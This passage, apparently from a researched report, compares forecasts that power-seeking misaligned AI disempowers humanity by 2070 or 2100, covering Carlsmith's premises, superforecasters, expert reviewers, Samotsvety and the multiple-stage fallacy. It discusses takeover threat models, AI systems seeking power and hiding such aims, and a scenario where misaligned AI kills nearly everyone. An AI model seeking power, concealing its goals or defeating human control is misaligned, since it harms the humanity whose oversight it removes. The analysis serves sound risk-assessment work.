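| High-impact failures | 65% | 13.5% | 40% |
| Disempowerment | 50% | 13.5% | 10% |
| Catastrophe | 85% | 20% | 95% |
| Overall forecast | 2.75% | 0.15% | about 0.3% |

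The reviewers' medians are within a few points of Carlsmith's on timelines, incentives and high-impact failures, and higher than his on alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Their 50% for disempowerment is ten times the superforecasters' final figure, the largest ratio for any premise. Disempowerment is therefore the superforecasters' main disagreement with these dozen specialists, as it is with Carlsmith.

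The reviewers' overall forecasts are lower than their answers on the premises suggest. The six medians multiply to about 9%, but the typical reviewer's overall figure was 2.75%, less than three times the superforecasters' final 1%. This is because many reviewers strongly doubted one premise, but which premise they doubted varied. The philosopher David Wallace gave a 10% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, gave 15% to alignment difficulty, and the software engineer gave 10% to high-impact failures. All three put the overall risk at 2% or less, but most reviewers didn't share their doubts about these premises, so the medians barely changed.

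The 25-fold figure also calls for caution because it comes from multiplying medians. The superforecasters' own overall forecast differs from Carlsmith's by only a factor of five. The ratios for single premises are more reliable than their product because each one compares answers to the same question.

The reviewers also disagreed with each other far more than the typical reviewer disagreed with the typical superforecaster. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, put the overall risk above 77%. He expected governments and companies to respond badly even to clear warnings, and thought that few AI systems would be capable enough to do enormous damage yet weak enough for people to stop. The philosopher David Thorstad put the risk at 0.00002%, nearly four million times lower. He gave the premise about alignment difficulty a probability of 0.1%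 and the one about disempowerment 0.5%, so he began to doubt the argument at an earlier premise than most superforecasters did.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues against the middle premises. He accepts that power often helps with a system's goals, which is why many people fear that AI systems will seek it, but he thinks we can infer little from this about how far a system would go to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A system that values people drinking green tea slightly too much is misaligned, but it has no reason to overthrow humanity. The power-seeking argument works only if AI systems care so little about people that they would permanently disempower humanity to gain power.

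This is a good point against anyone who moves straight from "imperfectly aligned" to "dangerous". Thorstad's evidence that future systems will have such scruples is weaker. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. That shows that the model understands why the plan is wrong, but not what a far more capable system would do with real opportunities. As he notes, a system that wanted to disempower people probably wouldn't say so.

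Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask, so these twelve people are not a random sample of experts, and some of them had worked on AI risk for years. Carlsmith wrote that the people he talks to most about the subject are heavily selected for being worried about it, and that this probably affects his own judgement. A broader group of AI researchers might give disempowerment a much lower probability than the reviewers' 50%.

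### Superforecasters with and without AI expertise

In the first round, the ten superforecasters with AI expertise had a median overall forecast of 0.15%, compared with about 0.3% for the eleven without it. Both figures are far below the expert reviewers' 2.75%. These results give no sign that superforecasters' forecasts were low because they knew too little about AI, since those with expertise should then have been more worried.

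Superforecasters with AI expertise gave higher probabilities than those without it to each of the first three premises, including 65% against 40% for alignment difficulty. But they gave only 13.5% to high-impact failures, a third of the other group's figure. They disagreed most with the expert reviewers about whether misaligned systems would do a trillion dollars of damage, while the other group disagreed most with the reviewers about disempowerment. The large difference on catastrophe, 20% against 95%, may be partly due to the question's wording, because some people seem to have answered it without assuming the earlier premises.

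The medians hide wide disagreement within two small groups, ten superforecasters with AI expertise and eleven without. Among the ten with AI expertise, four put the overall risk at 0.04% or less and three put it at 5% or more. The same group's answers on high-impact failures ranged from 0.001% to 80%. Two of the eleven without AI expertise also put the overall risk at 5% or more, and another could not decide between 20% and roughly zero. AI expertise does not appear to have brought these superforecasters closer to the expert reviewers, but the groups are too small to show whether it made them more sceptical.

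### Forecasts beyond 2070

Open Philanthropy also commissioned forecasts that did not use Carlsmith's premises. In May 2023 the superforecasters gave a 12% chance that AGI would exist by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The 40% is half the probability they gave for APS systems by 2070. AGI is a more demanding standard, but it's not obvious that this explains a gap that large.

Good Judgment's last question was whether, if AGI exists by 2070, humanity will go extinct or have its future potential drastically curtailed by 2200 because it lost control of AGI. The median forecast was 6%. In the tournament, superforecasters had put extinction by 2200 at 3% on the same assumption about AGI. The two figures are reasonably consistent, since Good Judgment's question included outcomes that people would survive.

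The 6% is harder to compare with the 1% for Carlsmith's argument. Dividing 1% by the 80% chance of APS systems gives about 1.25% as the risk by 2070 if such systems become feasible. The later question covered another 130 years and assumed that a more capable kind of AI had actually been built. It also counted any loss of control, whether or not it followed the six premises. Any of these differences could have raised the answer, as could the fact that the superforecasters gave a single number without working through a chain of conditions.

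### Carlsmith's response

When Good Judgment published the results in October 2023, Carlsmith wrote that he had moved somewhat, but not heavily, towards the superforecasters' views. He had not found their written arguments very persuasive, so he did not know how much weight to give the numbers alone, especially on long-range questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried about AI than he was. He saw even less reason to defer on the last premise, because he considered it largely a matter of ethics.

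He reasoned that the superforecasters' low forecasts had to make him less confident, since high ones would have made him more confident. The change could be small because he would have expected low forecasts anyway. He also became somewhat more sceptical of his own view because financial markets and most academic economists did not seem to expect explosive growth from AI.

His first reason is weaker than it looks, as he partly acknowledged. Much of the disagreement may be about how to weigh considerations that both sides already know. Good forecasters might do this better than other people without being able to explain how in a written review. Their forecasts would then contain information that their arguments do not, and unpersuasive arguments would not be a good reason to set the forecasts aside. Still, skill shown on questions that resolved within months may not carry over to questions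 about 2070.

Carlsmith has not since moved towards their estimate. In November 2025 he left Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put the probability that the technology companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's entire future in the "double-digit" range. He added that a year of working through the most promising plan he knew for making superintelligent AI safe had made him more pessimistic. He gave no end date or breakdown by premise, so the new figure doesn't show whether he still gives disempowerment a 40% probability.

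## Whether stage probabilities can be multiplied

In May 2023 the superforecasters' medians for Carlsmith's six premises multiplied to 0.2%, but their median forecast for the whole chain was 1%. Since the chain rule is a theorem, either people gave inconsistent probabilities or taking medians distorted the product. Individual answers from the first round, in September 2022, show some of both problems.

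### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute where Soares works, coined the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for a way of making almost any event look unlikely by listing many steps towards it, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying the probabilities. *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the standard example, an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver named six stages Trump had to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and six 50% chances multiply to about 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance at 75%.

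Yudkowsky's original description of the multiple stage fallacy, quoted in Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, puts the failure to use conditional probabilities "first and foremost". Silver had probably judged the late stages using his 2015 picture of Trump. But if Trump had already won the early contests, he would have to be a stronger candidate than Silver thought. Even people who know to use conditional probabilities may adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one.

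Yudkowsky describes two other mistakes. One is treating a stage as required when it may be optional. Trump, for example, won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight in Silver's last stage. The other is avoiding probabilities close to 100%, which makes every extra stage lower the total too much. The market's 75% meant something like an 80% chance of Trump getting enough delegates and a 90% chance of him then winning at the convention, and those estimates would have sounded overconfident coming from a pundit.

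This is only one forecast, and people remember it because it failed. Events with a 2% probability sometimes happen, and according to the same account, a low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable. Yudkowsky's advice never to use the method goes further than his example supports.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argued that a forecaster who wants to look reasonably uncertain will give each of *n* stages about 50%, which pushes the total towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% falls between them, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the multi-stage format. Soares's own quick answers gave 77% with three stages and 69% with six.

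He also thought that confidence in the later stages should rise if the first few come true, because whoever predicted them probably understood something important.

Carlsmith replied that some claims are conjunctions. The chance of winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack should be tiny, and splitting it into stages correctly shows why. He thought the AI argument needs at least three claims that someone could doubt independently, namely that AI arrives, that alignment is hard, and that people fail at it. He also doubted that his premises missed many routes to disaster, since nearly any scenario in which AI takes power includes a trillion dollars of damage and the disempowerment of humanity.

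He accepted part of the criticism. He was considering changing his figure for disempowerment, because the worlds that suffer a trillion dollars of damage may largely be those in which humanity loses power. His three-premise version of the argument also came to about 5%, rather than rising towards 12.5%, but this is weak evidence because he could have chosen those figures with the earlier total in mind.

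### Errors in the other direction

Multiplying stage probabilities can make either catastrophe or survival look unlikely, depending on which one the author splits into steps. Soares suggested comparing the chain for catastrophe with a chain for survival. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and the research culture is competent. With his illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, survival is 22.5% likely and catastrophe 77.5% likely. Carlsmith objected that people might survive without all three, for example by solving an easy problem in under 20 years. The objection is fair, and Yudkowsky makes the same one about Silver's optional convention stage.

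The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that lists of alternatives can mislead too. The probabilities of events that can't happen together add up, so if someone lists ten such routes to disaster and gives each 3% because 0.1% feels overconfident, the total is 30% instead of 1%.

A direct estimate avoids both problems but doesn't show the assumptions behind it. The imaginary forecasters Ben and Chloe, for example, both arrived at 1% for different reasons. Direct estimates of rare events can also change easily, as FRI found when it showed members of the public a list of other rare events. It is sensible to ask for both kinds of estimate and compare them. FRI built a coherence check into its later conditional-trees survey.

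### The individual answers

Good Judgment's survey asked the superforecasters whether the product of their answers differed much from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. Of the 21 people in the first round, 18 gave figures for all six premises and a clear overall figure. For 13 of those 18, the overall figure equals or nearly equals the product.

But some of the 13 may have calculated their overall figures by multiplying their stage answers. If so, those figures aren't an independent check and can't show whether working through the stages lowered their estimates.

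One of the five forecasters in the table gave figures that agree. "AI Expert" and "Non-expert" are Good Judgment's labels for superforecasters with and without AI expertise.

| Premise | AI Expert #3 | AI Expert #9 | AI Expert #4 | Non-expert #1 | Non-expert #6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 90% | 90% | 67.5% | 60% | 85% |
| Incentives | 60% | 80% | 72% | 95% | 95% |
| Alignment difficulty | 70% | 95% | 70% | 50% | 100% |
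| High-impact failures | 30% | 40% | 7% | 50% | 100% |
| Disempowerment | 70% | 15% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Catastrophe | 98% | 10% | 6% | 98% | 99% |
| Product | 7.8% | 0.4% | 0.007% | 2.8% | 16% |
| Stated total | 7.7% | 15% | 5% | 5% | 12% |

The remaining mismatch, for AI Expert #10, exists because the forecaster answered twice, using two definitions of strategic awareness, and Carlsmith averaged the answers when presenting the data.

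AI Expert #4's total is about 700 times the product. If the answers are conditional, that total is also impossible, because the first four premises multiply to only 2.4% and the whole chain can't be more likely than its first four links. Most likely, the 7%, 5% and 6% are forecasts of each event made without assuming the earlier premises, since all three are close to the stated total of 5%. The 6% should then be no higher than the 5% before it, but the difference is small. Read this way, the forecaster's conditional probabilities would be about 21% for high-impact failures and 71% for disempowerment. The same answers could therefore come from someone who expects human resistance to work or from someone who expects it to fail, depending on whether they are conditional.

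AI Expert #9 gave 15% both for disempowerment and overall, so the disempowerment figure may also be an unconditional forecast. If so, the conditional figure would be about 55%. This doesn't explain the 10% for catastrophe, which is lower than the overall 15%. The forecaster may instead have found the product too low and replaced it with a direct judgement, or counted disasters that the six premises leave out.

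Some of the expert reviewers made such adjustments. Kokotajlo, who raised the multiple-stage fallacy in his review, gave answers that multiply to 44% but put the overall risk at 65%. Another reviewer, Eli Lifland, kept his product of 30% for the six premises but gave 35–40% for existential catastrophe from AI by any route. Non-expert #6 gave a total below the product.

### Products of medians

Even if every forecaster is perfectly consistent, multiplying the group's medians can give the wrong answer. Suppose three people each doubt a different stage:

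| Forecaster | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erin | 90% | 90% | 10% | 8.1% |
| Farid | 90% | 10% | 90% | 8.1% |
| Grace | 10% | 90% | 90% | 8.1% |
| Median | 90% | 90% | 90% | 72.9% |

If three forecasters each give 10% to a different one of three stages and 90% to the other two, they all put the outcome at 8.1%, but the median probabilities for the stages multiply to 72.9%. Multiplying medians can also give too low a figure. If each forecaster instead gives 90% to a different stage and 10% to the other two, every individual total is 0.9%, but the medians multiply to 0.1%.

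Good Judgment's first round shows the same pattern as the table. Twenty superforecasters answered all six premises, and the median of their individual products is about 0.14%. The product of the six medians is 0.9%, more than six times as much. This difference largely explains why the median overall forecast that year, 0.3%, was so far below the product of the medians, since most of the forecasters gave overall forecasts consistent with their own answers on the premises.

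In May 2023 the product of the medians was too low instead. Taking medians can cause this too, but so can people distrusting the product and raising their totals. The public data for that round don't include individual answers that would show the cause.

Good Judgment's separate questions about AGI form a shorter chain, with a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 6% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, twelve times the product for the six premises. Yudkowsky and Soares would predict a higher total from fewer stages, but the later deadline and different definitions could also explain the difference.

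### Whether the disagreement stays in the same place

Multiplying each person's answers together and then taking the median gives a more reliable comparison than the 25-fold gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters. The table shows these medians for the first three premises (timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty) and for the last three. The reviewers' figures are approximate because a few answers are missing.

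| Forecasters | First three premises | Last three, if the first three hold |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 21% | 25% |
| Expert reviewers, median | 23% | 26% |
| Superforecasters in 2022, median | 21% | 1.1% |

The groups almost agree on the first three premises. The typical superforecaster in 2022 was about as worried as Carlsmith, although taking the median for each premise separately had made the superforecasters look more worried. Nearly all the disagreement is about what happens once dangerous systems are possible, tempting and hard to make safe. All 21 superforecasters gave the last three premises a lower combined probability than Carlsmith did, so this result doesn't depend on how their forecasts are averaged.

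Failure to condition is a more serious worry, because it would lower the answers where the superforecasters gave low probabilities. Carlsmith and the reviewers faced the same conditional questions, but the mistake could have affected the superforecasters more. Someone who finds an AI takeover far-fetched has to imagine a much less familiar world to answer these questions, and may not set aside enough of what they actually expect.

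Correcting AI Experts #4 and #9 as suggested above would raise the first-round median for disempowerment from 13.5% to 20%, still half of Carlsmith's figure and well below the reviewers' 50%. Both forecasters would also remain below Carlsmith on the last three premises combined. Two misread questions therefore can't account for the gap. But checking the arithmetic can't show whether a forecaster who multiplied correctly had fully imagined the earlier stages.

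Reluctance to give extreme answers does not explain the superforecasters' low figures well, because it would have pushed their answers up towards the middle. Their final median for disempowerment was 5%, and one of them had given 0.001% for high-impact failures.

It is less certain which of the last three premises matters most. In the first round, Carlsmith's figure was about three times the superforecasters' median for disempowerment and about twice their median for high-impact failures. Disempowerment stands out clearly only in the May 2023 medians. The catastrophe premise is the hardest of the three to compare because it has a moral element.

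## The Samotsvety team's forecasts

Good Judgment's superforecasters put the risk described in Carlsmith's report at about 1% by 2070. Samotsvety, another group of very accurate forecasters, discussed the same report and put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100. Several of its members are superforecasters, so forecasters with strong records don't all give low estimates of AI risk.

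### Members and record

Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started Samotsvety to compete on CSET-Foretell, a forecasting platform later renamed INFER. They then invited people who had high scores and left sensible comments, mostly from Good Judgment's public site, Good Judgment Open. A few came from INFER or Metaculus, another public forecasting site. Others joined through social connections, and Lifland acknowledged on the team's website that this tilted the group towards effective altruism.

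Samotsvety's *Team achievements* lists first places in the competition's 2020 and 2021 seasons. The scores are relative Brier scores, which compare a team's errors with those of other forecasters, and lower is better. In 2021 Samotsvety scored −3.259, the second-best team −0.889 and the platform's professional forecasters −0.267. An earlier version, *Team achievements* (2022), gives −2.43 and −1.039 for the top two teams, perhaps because some questions had not yet resolved. Samotsvety's home page quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's description of the team as "around twice as good as the next-best team". This fits the older figures, in which Samotsvety's lead over other forecasters is roughly twice the second team's, but it doesn't mean that Samotsvety's errors were half as large.

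The members' individual records are easier to interpret. Twelve members list Brier scores from Good Judgment Open that are between 63% and 82% of the median score they give for comparison. Eight of the sixteen people on the team's list hold the title of superforecaster, including four of the eleven who took part in the main AI survey. Most of the profiles date from 2023, so some of the four may have earned the title after the survey.

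Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023), in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, note that Samotsvety's record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolved within 12 months. The superforecasters' record has the same limitation.

### The September 2022 survey

Lifland surveyed the team after a reader of his review of *What We Owe the Future*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, asked for the team's forecasts. The FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange, had separately asked for forecasts on three questions. Eleven members, including Lifland, answered. He calculated separate figures for the five who had not been highly engaged effective altruists before they joined.

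| Question | All eleven | The five | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

For each question, Lifland removed the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. If he treated the subgroup the same way, each of its figures is based on only three forecasts.

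Trimming the extreme forecasts made little difference to the main results because the high and low ones largely cancelled out. If the ranges in the table include the forecasts that Lifland removed, putting them back raises the takeover figure from 25% to about 27% and the existential catastrophe figure from 38% to about 42%.

The members disagreed much more about the danger from AGI than about whether it would arrive. Their forecasts of the chance of AGI by 2100 ranged from 45% to 80%, but their forecasts of the chance that AGI would lead to an existential catastrophe, assuming it arrived, ranged from 4% to 98%.

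### Risk once powerful AI arrives

Dividing the takeover forecast by the forecast for transformative AI gives a rough conditional probability:

- all eleven: 25 ÷ 81 ≈ 31%
- the five: 14 ÷ 86 ≈ 16%

The five thought transformative AI slightly more likely than the whole group did, so their lower takeover forecast comes entirely from a lower estimate of the risk once such AI exists. They also gave a lower forecast on the FTX Foundation's direct question about existential catastrophe, at 23% compared with 38% for the whole group.

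These comparisons probably understate the difference between the subgroup of five and the other six members, because the figures for all eleven include the five. A rough calculation from the averages, ignoring the trimming, puts the other six at about 40% for a takeover and 75% for transformative AI. That implies a takeover risk of about one in two once such AI arrives, three times the subgroup's figure.

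The division is approximate because the two questions had different conditions. The takeover question was conditional on no other catastrophe coming before APS systems (Carlsmith's term for advanced, planning and strategically aware AI), and the other question was conditional on none coming before transformative AI. A takeover could happen without transformative AI if an APS system seized power before AI had transformed the economy. Lifland thought his own probabilities for the two kinds of AI were about the same, but other members may not have.

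The 31% may also be lower than the eventual risk because it counts only takeovers before 2100, and AI that arrived in 2095 would have only five years to take over. It makes sense that the direct question produced a higher figure, 38%, because it assumed AGI by 2070 and set no date for the catastrophe. It also covered every kind of existential catastrophe caused by AI, including misuse by people, which Lifland said made a real difference to his answer.

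The team's forecasts for AGI and transformative AI are also comparable, because the FTX Foundation defined AGI much as FRI's post-tournament survey did, by how profoundly it changes the world, which is close to the usual meaning of transformative AI. The 81% forecast for transformative AI assumed no earlier catastrophe, but the 73% forecast for AGI did not. Dividing 73% by 81% gives 90%, so the team seems to have left about a 10% chance that some disaster would prevent AGI this century. Similarly, two members said in the 2023 update that they would not go above 90% for AGI at any date, because civilisation might suffer an irrecoverable disaster first.

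### Members' reasons

Lifland's survey post gives no reasons for the forecasts, because the members didn't have time to write them up. He had published his own reasoning on 1 September 2022 in *My take on What We Owe the Future* (elifland, 2022). There he argues that MacAskill's estimate of about 3% for a misaligned takeover this century is too low, and answers Carlsmith's six premises with a deadline of 2100 instead of 2070.

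| Premise | Lifland, by 2100 | Carlsmith, by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 80% | 65% |
| Incentives | 85% | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | 75% | 40% |
| High-impact failures | 90% | 65% |
| Disempowerment | 80% | 40% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| Product | 35% | 5% |

Lifland based his 80% estimate for timelines partly on a study by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computing it would take to build transformative AI under several assumptions. Even under the most demanding one, that developers would need as many computations as all animals in history had performed, the study gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100. Lifland treated this as a soft lower bound. He also expected AI tools to speed up AI research, and thought 80 years was a long time for improving existing methods.

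He thought APS systems would be more useful than other kinds because AI seemed to have become more effective as it became more general and more like an agent. He found it hard to see how people could control something much more capable than themselves, and compared the alignment problem to a child hiring an adult to run a company. His main hope was that less dangerous AI could help with alignment research.

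Lifland disagrees most with the superforecasters about what would happen after a misaligned system is deployed. He reasoned that if developers deploy one such system, they will probably deploy many, because whatever makes alignment hard for one will make it hard for the others. Even if people were careful at first, the systems would keep getting more capable and more numerous. He therefore put the probability of high-impact failures at 90%.

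On disempowerment, he agreed with Soares that only a narrow range of capabilities would let AI do a trillion dollars of damage without defeating humanity. He gave humanity a 20% chance of keeping power, either because an early disaster would shock people into action or because killing everyone would turn out to be very hard.

Lifland's last three answers multiply to 68%, compared with 25% for Carlsmith and a median of about 1% for the superforecasters in 2022. People with good forecasting records disagree widely here, and Lifland's argument does not settle the disagreement. The range of capabilities may be narrow compared with everything AI could eventually do, but systems might still spend years inside it if progress were slow or people limited what the systems could access. People would then have time to respond to smaller failures.

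Lifland first published the total as 40%, then found that he had multiplied the six numbers incorrectly. He said that further thought could move his estimate to anywhere from 10% to 90%. His figure is higher than the team's 25%, so other members may not share all his reasons.

Sempere has publicly been more suspicious of arguments for AI danger. In a January 2023 update, he, Yagudin and Mann wrote that members had considered how much to worry about selection effects in the arguments they heard. Someone who thinks of a new way AI could cause disaster has a reason to publish it, while someone who finds the idea unconvincing may just move on to another subject. Readers can then see many arguments for danger and few replies, even if each argument is honest. According to the update, some members still gave substantial weight to more sceptical methods, such as estimating the chance of AGI from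 how long people have tried to build it without success.

In November 2025 Sempere wrote on Bluesky that some people badly want particular AI threat models to be right and bend the evidence to fit them. He called this "dangerous, unwise". He didn't name anyone or give a probability, and someone could agree with him and still think the overall risk is high.

### Forecasts since 2022

In January 2023, eight members forecast the arrival of AGI again at the request of Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. This time AGI meant a system that could pass a Turing test in which judges tried hard to expose it. The human competitors would be in the top 5% for general and specific knowledge and could consult experts. Because AI might transform the economy without passing this test, the team asked members to follow the spirit of the definition.

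Members of the team gave AGI an average chance of 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Individual forecasts for 2030 were all between 20% and 40%. The years by which members gave AGI a 50% chance averaged 2041.

The team has an excellent short-range record, but its estimate of the chance of AGI within the next two decades rose considerably in four months. Yagudin and colleagues describe the earlier forecasts as "a bit lower", though in September 2022 the team had given only a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042. Most of the same people took part both times. The new definition may account for some of the difference, since passing a Turing test could be easier than replacing all human labour. The members also said they had thought more about year-by-year progress, used the latest AI systems and seen Microsoft discuss investing billions more in OpenAI.

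In October 2024 the team forecast deaths over a much shorter period. It gave a 10% chance that AI would directly kill more than a million people in any one year of the following decade, compared with 23% for war and 22% for a natural pandemic (Samotsvety 2024). Six members answered the AI question, giving 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. One wrote that their estimate moved between 0.2% and 20%.

The comments are anonymous, but one forecaster's figures show how the 40% was probably reached. This person gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years. The chance of a million deaths from AI in a year was 70% if it arrived and 20% if it did not:

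0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40.

The second part covers disasters that could happen without superintelligence, such as misuse of AI or a war fought with it. It adds 12 percentage points that a chain of conditional forecasts starting with the arrival of superintelligence would leave out.

This forecast cannot be compared directly with the 25% for takeover, because a million deaths would be far less severe than the loss of human control and could result from people using AI as a weapon. The categories also overlap. If an army used a biological weapon invented by AI in a third world war, the deaths would count under AI, biological weapons and war.

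Lifland now works on AI forecasting with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project. Their 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, has one ending in which misaligned AI kills nearly everyone and another in which people keep control. In *50*, an August 2026 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland agreed that the good ending requires more luck than humanity should expect. The writers had tried to write a good ending in which people had enough time to solve alignment, but couldn't make the necessary international politics seem realistic. He also said they wanted a second ending partly so that readers wouldn't overestimate how confident they were of disaster.

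Lifland's timelines have also shortened. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months, and that Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. An earlier date would leave less time to solve alignment, but it isn't evidence that misaligned systems would defeat human resistance.

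### Why Samotsvety's estimates are higher

The closest comparison is Good Judgment's question about AGI by 2070, on which superforecasters gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe by 2200. Samotsvety's 38% is about six times as high, but part of the gap comes from differences between the questions. Samotsvety's had no end date and also counted catastrophes other than loss of control.

Selection explains some of the remaining gap. Leaving out people who were already committed effective altruists narrows it, but the subgroup's 23% is still about four times the superforecasters' 6%. The subgroup is an imperfect test, though, because one of the five already sympathised with effective altruism and several of the team's members became more involved after joining. All five had also chosen to spend time with a group interested in AI risk.

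The founders, however, say they recruited mainly for accuracy and good comments. Lifland expected "tons of skepticism" when the team discussed Carlsmith's report, but nearly everyone gave at least a 5% chance that power-seeking AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave 10% or more. His surprise suggests that he hadn't recruited people for their views on AI.

When deciding how far to defer to others, Lifland gave the most weight to people with good judgement who had studied AI risk forecasting at length, such as Cotra and Carlsmith. He ranked Samotsvety next, followed by superforecasters, but admitted he was biased towards Samotsvety, his own team. He gave Metaculus little weight because its users have an incentive to answer many questions quickly. He guessed that fewer than a fifth of the users forecasting AI had put in as much work as it takes to read Carlsmith's report.

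That may explain differences with Metaculus, but it explains the gap with Good Judgment less well. Good Judgment's first 21 superforecasters had all reviewed Carlsmith's report, while some members of Samotsvety had only skimmed it or watched a presentation. Carlsmith was one of the people Lifland trusted most, yet even his revised estimate of more than 10% by 2070 could be well below the team's 25% by 2100. Long discussion also did little to reduce disagreement between the two sides in FRI's adversarial collaboration.

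Group influence is harder to rule out. Samotsvety discussed Carlsmith's report section by section over several weekly meetings, so the eleven forecasts were not independent. The very wide range shows that members did not simply copy one another, but discussion can raise a group's average without producing agreement. Good Judgment's median for disempowerment fell after its team discussion, so debate may push a group further in the direction it already leans, though new members could also explain the fall. Samotsvety published no forecasts from before its meetings to show how far its members moved.

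The averaging method probably doesn't explain the high figures, because the median of the six AI forecasts from 2024 would have been 13%, higher than the team's 10%. Lifland did not publish the individual answers from 2022, so readers can't tell whether the four superforecasters in that survey agreed with their teammates or with the superforecasters at Good Judgment.

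## The first link: whether and when powerful AI arrives

The simplest reason to put the chance of extinction from AI at a fraction of 1% would be doubt that anyone will build sufficiently powerful AI this century. Samotsvety's members had little such doubt, giving transformative AI an 81% chance of arriving by 2100. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected powerful AI later than the experts did, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which question they were answering.

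### Dates in the 2022 tournament

One question was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. Making a well-known writer the judge saves the organisers from writing a definition that a system could meet on a technicality. Forecasters then have to predict Bostrom as well as AI, and one team listed "Nick Bostrom Convincing" among the possible obstacles. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the medians:

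| Bostrom affirms AGI by | Superforecasters (27–32 people) | All experts (12–15) | AI experts (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |

The AI experts thought AGI by 2030 was nine times as likely as the superforecasters did, but the ratio fell to a little over two for 2050 and 1.2 for 2100. The groups disagreed much more about how soon AGI would come than about whether it would come this century. The sample included only five AI experts, though the larger group of experts from all fields, which includes those five, gave almost the same answers for 2050 and 2100.

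A second question asked when "advanced AI" would arrive. This meant the first single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, answer questions well in many fields, solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from no more than 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046. Both groups were very unsure, and the 14-year gap between their medians is small compared with their 90% ranges, which ran from 2035 to 2120 for the superforecasters and from 2029 to 2100 for the AI experts.

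Discussion narrowed the spread of the superforecasters' answers by about 40% on both questions. The spread of the AI experts' answers grew by a third on advanced AI and tripled on the Bostrom question, although in a group of five one person could have caused these increases.

One team traced its disagreement to members extrapolating from different trends. Some projected from the language models of the previous year or two, while others looked back on about 75 years of AI research and its many missed promises. Forecasters with later dates thought larger models would run into limits and AGI would need a new breakthrough. They also doubted that skill at single tasks would turn into general ability, partly because most human behaviour isn't recorded as training data. Forecasters with earlier dates replied that AI had lately been reaching milestones ahead of predictions. That reply looks better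 now than in 2022, since superforecasters underestimated recent progress more than AI experts did, according to Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

### AGI and transformative AI by 2070

In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked directly about AGI by 2070, and the forecasts were much lower, at 13% from the superforecasters and 20% from the AI experts. The 13% is at least consistent with the superforecasters' extinction forecasts, which implied at most a 22.5% chance of AGI by 2070.

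Multiplying these figures by the survey's conditional forecasts of extinction shows how much of the gap comes from each link. Transformative AI again means a year in which world output grows by more than 15%.

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Both | 0.13% | 1.2% | 9 |
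| Transformative AI by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% | 3.9 |
| Extinction by 2100, if transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| Both | 0.04% | 0.45% | 12 |

The definition of powerful AI changes which link looks most important. If the first link is AGI, the groups mostly agree about arrival and disagree about what follows, but if it is transformative AI, they disagree slightly more about arrival than about what follows. These comparisons use products of medians, so they are only a rough guide.

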